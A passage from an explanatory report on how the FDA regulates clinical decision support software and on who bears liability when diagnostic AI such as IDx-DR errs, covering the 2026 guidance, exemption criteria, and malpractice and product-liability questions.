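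The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, which encouraged developers to offer several answers even when only one was sensible. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions, because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the recommendation. It also expects the maker to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has been tested.

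The table applies these rules to the kinds of program described so far.

| Program | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A critique of a doctor's diagnosis, like QMR's | Exempt | The doctor can check each finding |
| An LLM that comments on a doctor's notes | Exempt only if the doctor can review its basis | The model's reasons may not reflect how it reached the advice |
| A warning that a patient may be having a stroke | Regulated | Too urgent for review |
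| Software that marks growths during colonoscopy | Regulated | Analyses images |
| IDx-DR | Regulated | Analyses images, and no clinician reviews the result |
| A program that diagnoses or prescribes for a patient directly | Not exempt | The advice does not go to a professional |

The exemption in the law depends on whether a clinician can review the advice, not on whether anyone does. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could check every recommendation against textbooks and the case itself, and many still followed the wrong ones. The exemption therefore protects patients less than it appears to. The FDA could require makers to test, as the Pakistani researchers did, whether typical users catch typical errors. Such tests would be more expensive than writing an explanation, but they would check the exemption's assumption that clinicians who can review advice will catch its errors.

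Utah's agreements suspend state rules but leave federal law unchanged. Federal drug law still requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to prescribe, and it was plainly written with people in mind. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Its sponsors presumably did not think the present law was clear enough.

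### Who is liable

When a program advises a doctor, liability for malpractice depends mostly on whether the doctor took the care that is customary in the profession. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that this standard is hard to apply to AI because using it is not yet customary and declining to use it is not negligent. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

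If the system acts alone, a court has no doctor's decision to examine. The patient might sue the developer for a defective product or for carelessness in building it. The clinic could be at fault if it used the system on the wrong patients or let untrained staff take the pictures. A doctor might still be liable for choosing the system or for ignoring one of its results.

In 2019, the American Medical Association said that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk of a misdiagnosis, and that they must accept liability for it and carry insurance. IDx agreed to do so for its retinal system, and Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its program. Graber and Bailey's argument that a program's designers owe something to its patients thus became a business practice, at least for these two companies. Insurance provides money to pay a claim, but a court still has to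 decide whether anyone was at fault.

FDA authorisation may also affect a legal claim. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to shield devices from state-law suits when the agency had cleared them because they resembled existing ones. In 2008 it held that devices which had passed the agency's most demanding review were protected from many such suits. IDx-DR came through a third route, for new devices of low or moderate risk, where the law is less settled.

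A patient whose retinopathy IDx-DR missed would also find it hard to prove fault. The FDA authorised the system knowing that it missed about one case in eight, so a single miss does not show that anything was defective. The patient would have to show that the program performed worse than it should have or that the clinic misused it. If the program worked as tested, the patient may have lost sight to an error that the regulator had accepted, and it is not obvious who would be liable for negligence.
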